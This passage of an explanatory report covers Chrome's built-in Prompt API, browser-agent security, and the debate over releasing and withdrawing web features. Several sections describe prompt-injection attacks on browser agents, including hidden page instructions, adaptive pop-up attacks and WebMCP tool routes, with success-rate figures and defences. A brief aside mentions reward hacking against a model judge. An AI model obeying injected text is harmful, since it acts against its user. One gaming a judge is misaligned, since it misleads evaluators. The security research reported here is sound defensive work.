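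Mint's test shows that a model as small as Gemini Nano can carry out such an attack if a developer gives it enough power. The recipe site couldn't have done this, because a website can't read or operate the user's other tabs. Mint found no flaw in Chrome, and its test doesn't show that real products would fail in the same way, because the extensions had no users, ran automatically on every page and didn't ask before acting.

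Mint recommends limiting what an agent can do and where it can send data, and requiring the user's approval for steps such as payments. It also advises organisations to disable the Prompt API until they need it. Doing so would have stopped these two extensions, but not an extension that used a cloud model.

### A flaw in Chrome's Gemini panel

Chrome also has its own assistant, separate from the Prompt API, in a side panel that can summarise the current page and carry out tasks. The panel loads Google's Gemini web app and gives it powers it doesn't have in an ordinary tab, including access to local files, screenshots, the camera and the microphone.

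Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that an extension with only basic permissions could insert its own code into this panel and gain those powers. The flaw, CVE-2026-0628, involved a permission that ad blockers use to alter web requests. Chrome deliberately lets extensions alter the Gemini site in a normal tab, but it had failed to block this in the panel. Once a victim had installed a malicious extension and opened Gemini, the extension could start the camera and microphone with no consent or further action from the victim.

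Unit 42 rated the flaw high severity and reported it to Google on 23 October 2025. Google released a fix in early January 2026, in Chrome 143, according to SecurityWeek. Unit 42 demonstrated the attack to Google but did not describe any use of it against real users.

The extension inserted code instead of steering the model with text, so this was not prompt injection. Google could therefore fix it by restoring a boundary between the extension and the panel. Prompt injection offers no such boundary to restore, because an assistant that reads a hostile page is doing what its makers intended. Both kinds of attack become more serious as browser makers give the assistant more powers.

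### Can defences protect browser agents?

Browser agents, which use a model to operate websites for the user, have become safer against crude attacks. Chen and colleagues, some of whom work at the AI search company Perplexity, collected injections that its browser agent had met on real sites. When they repeated these unchanged against seven models, only 0.49% to 4.00% succeeded. They then let an automated attacker revise each injection after every failure, up to a total of 64 attempts:

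| Model used as the agent | Original injections | After revision | After revision, if the attack had to change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

The low rates in the first column are therefore weak evidence of how the models would handle a determined attacker. The last column covers attacks that had to alter files, messages or other data, not just the agent's answer. The better models resisted these more often, which is somewhat reassuring because such attacks usually do more harm.

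Adding a defence may not help much against an attacker who knows about it. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested 10 defences for agents that see only screenshots and 11 for agents that also receive a list of the page's elements. The defences warned the agent, looked for suspicious content, or used a model to check whether each action fitted the user's task. The researchers showed the agents harmless-looking pop-ups whose buttons led to an attacker's page or download. The attacker could revise the pop-up for up to ten rounds using feedback from the defended agent. The attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average.

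Lan and Kaul's design relies less on a model's judgement. Its first layer, which uses Chrome's built-in model, looks for text that the page hides from the user. Used alone, the checks in the browser missed 86.9% of attacks that relied on the meaning of their text. A larger model in the cloud then examines the text for manipulation. Finally, fixed rules compare each planned request with a list of approved sites and with the user's goal. If the user asked only for a summary, for example, the rules block any request to send or delete data. With all three layers, fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded, even when the attacks were adaptive.

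The two results aren't directly comparable, because the attacks differed and Zhang and colleagues didn't test fixed rules of this kind. Clever wording can't change a list of approved sites, which is an advantage of such rules. But they restrict the agent, which couldn't compare prices at a shop that wasn't on its list. An attacker could still try to misuse an approved site.

### Tools that websites offer to agents

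A browser agent normally has general abilities, such as clicking and typing, and reads the page to decide how to use them. WebMCP, a proposed interface that Google is testing, lets a site offer agents specific tools instead. In an example from Chrome for Developers' *Imperative API*, a shop registers a tool called get_order_status and specifies what input it accepts. The agent chooses when to call the tool, and the shop's code looks up the order. An origin trial of WebMCP began with Chrome 149 (Chrome for Developers, 2026).

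Offering an agent narrow tools gives a site more control over what the agent can do there. For example, a bank could offer a transfer tool that always requires the customer's approval. Mint prefers narrow tools because a model can combine clicks into an action that nobody foresaw, which is much harder with a tool that does one thing. These tools help less if the agent can still click and type on the same page.

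WebMCP also creates new routes for injection. The agent reads each tool's description and results, which may contain a hostile site's instructions or a stranger's comment. W3C's *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* warns that an attacker could also use the agent's input to a tool to attack the site that offers it, and gives a bank's password-reset tool as an example of an attractive target.

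By default, other websites and cross-origin iframes can't see or use a site's tools, though the site can grant access to specific origins. This normal access control stops a hostile page from calling a bank's tool directly, but text on the page can still steer an agent into calling it, because the agent is allowed to use the tool.

Sites can label a tool as returning untrusted content, as having serious consequences, or as only reading data. These labels help an honest site warn the agent, but a hostile site can omit them or lie. According to Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns*, Google therefore advises agent developers to assume that a tool can change things unless it is labeled read-only, but this still relies on the label being true. Google also recommends limiting which origins an agent can deal with and using a second model to check its plans.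 Johann Hofmann of the Chrome team acknowledged on Chromium's mailing list in February 2026 that there was "a lot we have to get right here" (*Ready for Developer Testing*).

If a site labels a tool as consequential, the agent or browser can ask the user to confirm before it books a trip or transfers money. This confirmation prompt is more useful than one asking whether a site may run a language model, because the user can judge a payment from its amount and recipient. The browser would have to take those details from the action itself, because if the agent wrote the question, the text that had misled the agent could also mislead the user.

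## Can a risky browser feature be withdrawn once websites depend on it?

WebMCP is still in an origin trial, so Google can redesign or drop it without affecting many sites. The Prompt API left that stage in May 2026. If it turns out to be harmful, Google will have to take it away from sites that have built on it, and browser makers have a mixed record of doing that.

### How Chrome adds a feature

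Chrome's developers announce new web features on a public mailing list, in messages called intents. They post one when they start a prototype, one when they want to test it on real websites, and one when they want to release it. Denicola (2025) announced the Prompt API in *Intent to Prototype* on 28 April. On 16 May, Mike Taylor, one of the people who approve such requests, agreed in *Intent to Experiment* (2025) to test it on real websites in an origin trial from Chrome 139 to Chrome 144. A request for more time followed on Chromium's list that December, and the trial continued until Chrome 147.

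Origin trials are meant to keep features removable, so Google normally ends a trial early if use of the feature reaches 0.5% of Chrome's page loads. Browser makers used to test features by giving them temporary names with prefixes such as "-webkit-". Firefox had to start supporting WebKit's prefixes in 2016 because so many sites used them in finished pages.

A general release needs approval from three of Chromium's API owners, a small group of engineers from Google, Microsoft and other companies. The Prompt API got its three approvals within a week of Bogadi's request on 1 April 2026. The release directly followed the trial, so the sites in the trial never lost access to the feature.

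After Chrome releases a feature, the browser's usage counters record how often pages use it. The Prompt API has a counter for each command. These counters can show how many pages start a session, but not whether a page would still work if the model's answers changed.

Google can also switch a feature off remotely, without waiting for people to update Chrome, as it did with WebUSB in 2018. Organisations can often set policies that differ from the default, and Bogadi's request listed two that turn the Prompt API off.

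### How Chrome removes a feature

Chromium removes a feature through the same process it uses to add one. A developer posts an intent to remove the feature, usually with usage figures from the counters, and three API owners have to agree. Chrome then warns site owners in its developer tools. Sites that need more time can sometimes register for a temporary exemption, like the one for SharedArrayBuffer that Chromium kept extending.

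Plug-ins were among the most dangerous features that browsers removed. These programs, such as Oracle's Java and Microsoft's Silverlight, ran inside web pages with the same access to the computer as any installed program. Attackers exploited Java so often that in January 2013 the US Department of Homeland Security advised people to disable it in their browsers. That September, Google announced that Chrome would stop supporting this kind of plug-in. In the previous month, 15% of Chrome users had run Silverlight and 8.9% had run Java, which Chrome already blocked by default. By late 2014, usage had fallen to 11% for Silverlight and 3.7% for Java. Chrome turned the plug-ins off in April 2015 but let organisations turn them back on by policy until it dropped support entirely that September.

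Adobe's Flash, which played videos, games and animations, lasted longer because Chrome ran it through a newer, more isolated plug-in system, but new security flaws kept appearing. In July 2017 Adobe announced that it would end Flash at the end of 2020, and the main browser makers published matching plans. Google said then that 17% of desktop Chrome users opened a page with Flash on a given day, down from 80% three years earlier. Browsers could already play video without a plug-in. Apple had never allowed Flash on the iPhone, so any site that wanted mobile visitors already needed a version without it. The main losses were old games and animations that no longer had anyone to convert them.

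Geolocation was different because Chrome removed it only from pages sent over plain HTTP, where someone on the same network could intercept the visitor's location. Chrome's developers proposed the change in early 2015 and made it in Chrome 50, in April 2016. Many store finders and similar pages still used HTTP, but their owners could keep the feature by switching to HTTPS. Switching had just become cheaper because Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service, began offering free certificates to everyone in December 2015. Firefox made the same change in 2017.

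Google failed to remove third-party cookies from Chrome. An outside company, such as an advertising network, stores these small pieces of data in the browser and reads them again on other sites to track people across the web. In January 2020 Google said it intended to phase them out within two years. It postponed this in 2021, 2022 and 2024, and blocked them for only 1% of users, in a test. In July 2024 it abandoned the plan and proposed asking users to choose whether to allow them, but it dropped that idea too in April 2025.

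Safari had blocked third-party cookies by default since 2020, so removing them was technically possible. But Google, unlike Apple, depends on web advertising. Publishers and advertising companies said Google's proposed replacements would hurt them, and the UK's competition regulator investigated whether the change would favour Google's own advertising business. Google had to satisfy the regulator before removing the cookies.

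| Feature | Main reason for removal | Use at the time | Time from announcement to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java, Silverlight and similar plug-ins | Security flaws and crashes | 8.9% of Chrome users a month for Java, 15% for Silverlight | 2 years |
| Flash | Security flaws | 17% of desktop Chrome users a day | Almost 3½ years |
| Geolocation over HTTP | Interception of the visitor's location | Common on store finders and similar pages | A little over 1 year |
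| Third-party cookies | Tracking | Central to online advertising | Abandoned after more than 4 years |

Risky features were easier to withdraw when site owners had a replacement they could adopt without waiting for other companies. With third-party cookies, a site's income could depend on a chain of advertising companies that all had to change their systems. The number of people using a feature mattered less. Flash disappeared although millions of people still used it every day, while Chrome still lets embedded frames read a device's battery status because nobody finished checking which sites would break.

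### The review that the TAG withdrew

Most of these removals took years, so careful review before release matters. The TAG provides one such review, which Chromium's developers are expected to request. Its reviews are advisory, so the API owners can still approve a feature the TAG objects to.

The W3C TAG discussed the Prompt API for three months before publishing its critical review on 26 August 2025. Its minutes show that members had doubts about the text. On 11 August someone remarked that the draft looked as if ChatGPT had written it. A week later one member, Jeffrey, warned that Google would think the group hadn't read the proposal.

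Denicola's reply on the day of publication supported this. Denicola pointed out the non-existent quotations and a whole section of the proposal, on output formats, that the review had overlooked. Denicola also suspected that an AI had written parts of it. The TAG withdrew the review the next day, apologised and promised to start again.

The errors didn't affect the review's main complaint, which was that the same prompt could give different results in different browsers and that developers had no shared minimum to rely on. Denicola didn't dispute that outputs would vary, and objected mostly that the review kept repeating the point. TAG members had raised the problem in May, when Martin asked how anyone would write a test case. Xiaocheng suggested having another model judge the answers. Martin replied "reward hacking", meaning that a model can learn to score well with the judge without getting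 better at the task.

The second review ended without consensus, but it led to some changes. Google adopted new names from the review for several commands in February 2026. It also left out the settings that control how varied the replies are, because different models might not support the same ones.

When Bogadi requested the release in April, the form listed the TAG's review as "Issues addressed". Rick Byers, an API owner at Google, noted that all 14 issues arising from the TAG's feedback were still open, with little comment. Mike Wasserman, who works on the Prompt API at Google, explained that the team had concentrated on problems it couldn't fix after the release. Byers counted three of these, all resolved, and accepted that the rest could wait. This was reasonable if they really could wait, which depends on whether Google can change the feature later.

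Byers also noticed that most of the shared tests seemed to be failing. Wasserman attributed nearly all the failures to model downloads that took too long for the test system. In a manual run, the commands due for release passed 90 of their 95 tests. Those tests mainly check that the commands behave correctly, not that two models give equally useful answers, so the results didn't settle the TAG's main complaint.

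### Microsoft's late objection

On 30 April, three weeks after the third approval, another API owner, Alex Russell of Microsoft, objected. He apologised for having missed the approvals and asked Google to switch the feature off remotely in Chrome 148 and go back to an origin trial. He thought that sites relying on a model with no fixed version could break badly when the model changed. Microsoft's experiments also suggested that a differently trained model might not match Chrome's on images and audio. Russell had seen little public evidence that developers wanted the feature.

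The objection surprised Google. Bogadi had said in the request that Edge would release the same interface with a different model, and Reilly Grant of the Chrome team said the concern hadn't come up in the two companies' regular meetings. Grant conceded that Google had done a poor job of publishing developers' feedback. Wasserman offered two published case studies and said other partners hadn't yet agreed to be named.

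Byers rejected the request to switch the feature off. Chrome 148 had already reached some users, and Google generally reserves the remote switch for emergencies that could significantly harm users. Using the switch was also risky because Google hadn't been testing Chrome with the feature off. Chrome for Developers (2026) announced the release on 5 May. Russell said that Edge would keep the feature off and that other browsers built on Chromium seemed likely to do the same.

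They also disagreed about when to test a change of model. Google was preparing to move to a newer one, and Russell asked why it couldn't do so during a trial, when the change would harm few sites. Russell wrote that approving a release is "permission to pour the API concrete". Grant answered that the trial had too few users for Google to learn much. Chrome had already changed models once during the trial, and Grant expected better feedback from a change after the release. Both were right about the evidence, since a change after a large release would reveal more problems than one during a small trial, but would do so by breaking websites.

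### Why Mozilla and WebKit object

Mozilla opposed the Prompt API before Google released it. Jake Archibald made Mozilla's fullest objection in a statement that CyberInsider reported. He argued that developers adjust their prompts until a particular model gives good answers, and that the adjusted prompts may work badly with other models.

Archibald gave an example, quoted in a Hacker News discussion, of using a Gemini model to write announcements for a home automation system. A loudspeaker read them in a British voice, but the wording sounded American. When he told the model the voice was British, it produced a caricature of British slang, and he had to tell it to tone this down. A different model might have got the wording right from the start, and the instruction to tone it down could have made its announcements worse.

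If thousands of developers make such adjustments for Gemini Nano because most of their visitors use Chrome, another browser's model will look worse on their sites, even if it is better in general. The other browser maker can make its model behave like Gemini Nano, use Google's model, or accept poor results. In May 2025, Martin similarly told the TAG that the design would spread models according to browsers' existing market share.

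Maciej Stachowiak, who leads WebKit at Apple, called this danger "calcification", meaning that sites come to depend on the quirks of one model. He asked what Google would do if it happened. Google could deliberately break the affected sites or keep switching between models, but either would make the web less stable. He thought it risky to wait for actual harm without a plan to repair it. Bogadi's request, written earlier, recorded WebKit's position as "No signal".

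Mozilla also objected that developers must accept Google's Generative AI Prohibited Uses Policy to use the Prompt API in Chrome. The policy forbids some things that are legal, such as certain kinds of misleading content. If a visitor to recipes.example types something forbidden into a form and the site passes it to the model, it isn't clear whether the visitor, the site or Google is responsible. Archibald expected cautious developers to find out which model they were using and restrict what their sites did with it. *Lazy and Prompt*, an essay by a web developer, makes the same complaint and argues that a feature opposed by the makers of the other two browser engines isn't a web standard at all. CyberInsider reports that even Denicola, who no longer works at Google, thought the policy unsuitable for a web feature and probably impossible to enforce.

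### Google's case for going ahead

Grant wanted the browser to choose the model so that all sites could share one. Chrome could still report the model's version to sites, but Grant worried that developers would then write separate code for each version. Many sites used to write separate code for each browser, checking the browser's name instead of its features, and people with less common browsers often got a broken page.

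Mozilla fears that withholding the model's name could lead to the same outcome, because developers may try to work out the name from the model's replies. Google's approach may still discourage developers who would read a version number but wouldn't bother to run tests to identify the model.

Denicola thought that most developers would treat the model as an optional extra, and that having different models in different browsers would encourage developers to write prompts that work with all of the models. But developers would have that incentive only if people used a second model. Grant warned Russell that keeping the feature off in Edge would guarantee that developers tested only with Chrome. Microsoft's caution may therefore have made the dependence it feared more likely.

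Byers accepted the risks but thought waiting was risky too. If the web can't support software agents, he argued, people and businesses may move to closed services such as chatbots that absorb the functions of other apps. He was also willing to break sites that relied on one model's quirks. Chromium had once corrected a non-standard way of drawing borders even though this broke Gmail's mobile site.

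Byers compared differences between models to differences in speed. Browsers already run the same page at different speeds, and their makers compete on performance while agreeing on shared benchmarks. The comparison is useful but limited, because a faster browser benefits almost every site, while a more capable model can be worse for a site whose prompt was written to correct the old model's mistakes.

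### What the API owners asked for

The API owners met twice to discuss the objections, and Byers posted their conclusions on 22 May. They agreed that there was "significant cause for concern" about whether sites would work with different models. They asked Google to consider four measures and say what it could deliver within three to six months, but they didn't ask it to withdraw the feature.

They considered an open evaluation suite the most important. It would contain tasks based on how real sites use the Prompt API, and anyone could compare the scores of different browsers' models. This is close to the testable minimum that the TAG had recommended in its withdrawn review. Microsoft's latest manual evaluation, in which the two browsers had similar results, encouraged the API owners. Before an update, a browser maker could use a suite to find common tasks that the new model does worse. But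 the suite can't include every site's prompt, and model makers might train their models to do well on it, as Martin's remark about reward hacking suggests.

The API owners also said they would accept a higher risk of breaking existing sites if a change made browsers more compatible with one another. Chrome could support both the old and new forms for a few months and then remove the old one. They reasoned that sites already have to check whether the feature exists, because many browsers lack it. As a last resort, Chrome could therefore rename the interface, and sites looking for the old name would behave as if the browser had no model.

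For smaller browsers, they wanted Chromium to include a fully open-source implementation that performs about as well as Chrome's. They also asked Google to share developers' feedback and bug reports whenever it changes the model, so that other browser makers could learn from them.

### Where the browsers stand

Microsoft's position has changed the most. In June, the company announced a developer preview of a new small model, Aion-1.0-Instruct (Microsoft, 2026). On 19 November, the finished model replaced Phi-4-mini as Edge's built-in model, and Microsoft opened an origin trial of the Prompt API (Faisal, 2026). Until then, developers could use the API only in preview versions of Edge, by changing a setting. Registered sites can now use it with ordinary visitors.

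Aion Instruct has 2.3 billion parameters and runs on some computers without a separate graphics card, whereas Phi-4-mini needed at least 5.5 GB of graphics memory. Microsoft published Aion Instruct under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, so smaller browsers could adopt it. Their results would then resemble Edge's, but not necessarily Chrome's.

| Browser | Position on the Prompt API | Latest date |
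|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Available to all HTTPS sites on qualifying desktop computers | November 2026 |
| Edge | Origin trial for registered sites, using Aion Instruct | November 2026 |
| Firefox | Mozilla opposes it | August 2026 |
| Safari | WebKit opposes it | August 2026 |

The date for Chrome comes from TrendAI, and the dates for Firefox and Safari come from MDN. MDN warned in its overview in August that two browser vendors opposed the feature. Google was also working on an Android version that would use the phone's own model.

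Microsoft changed Edge's model before letting live sites use the interface, so the change could break little. It is taking more care on Windows, where apps already use another built-in model, Phi Silica. *Microsoft Aion Instruct* (Al-Joundi, 2026), a transition plan published on 13 November, tells developers how to prepare their apps, so Microsoft evidently doesn't expect every app to keep working unchanged. The new model is due on test versions of Windows in December and on ordinary Copilot+ PCs, Microsoft's category of computers built for AI, in January 2027.

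### Replacing an unsafe model

Dependence on one model could also delay security fixes. Some flaws are in the software that runs the model, such as an error in how it processes images. Google can fix these like any other Chrome bug, and the model's answers should stay the same. Other flaws are in the model's behaviour. If Gemini Nano turned out to follow hidden instructions in readers' reviews unusually often, Google might have to retrain or replace it, which could change its answers to every site's prompts.

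Suppose recipes.example has spent weeks adjusting its prompts so that the browser's model never leaves out an allergy warning. A new version of the model is better at resisting hidden instructions but sometimes omits the warning. The update would make the model safer for sites that summarise strangers' text but more dangerous for readers of recipes.example. Google could update the model and apologise if only a few sites had this problem. If thousands did, it would be under pressure to wait, and every site would remain more vulnerable to hidden instructions in the meantime.

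Supporting two forms for a few months, as the API owners suggested, works for renaming a command but isn't a good way to fix a security flaw. If pages could choose between the current model and a new one, a hostile page would choose the weaker one. Keeping both would also take about 8.5 GB of disk space if they were the same size.

The Web Models API proposal would have each site name the model release it wants, so no site would unknowingly receive a replacement. But sites could keep requesting a release with a known flaw. Browsers would need a way to refuse unsafe releases, and refusing one would break the sites that had named it.

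In an emergency, Google could switch the Prompt API off remotely. This would disrupt websites much less than ending Flash did, as long as they treat the model as optional. Most have to, since Firefox, Safari, phones and many older computers don't offer it. The exceptions are probably internal company tools and other sites built for people who all use Chrome on suitable computers. Site owners can check whether their pages depend on the model by running them without it. Google would need to test Chrome itself the same way. Byers was reluctant to use the switch in May partly because Chrome lacked such tests.
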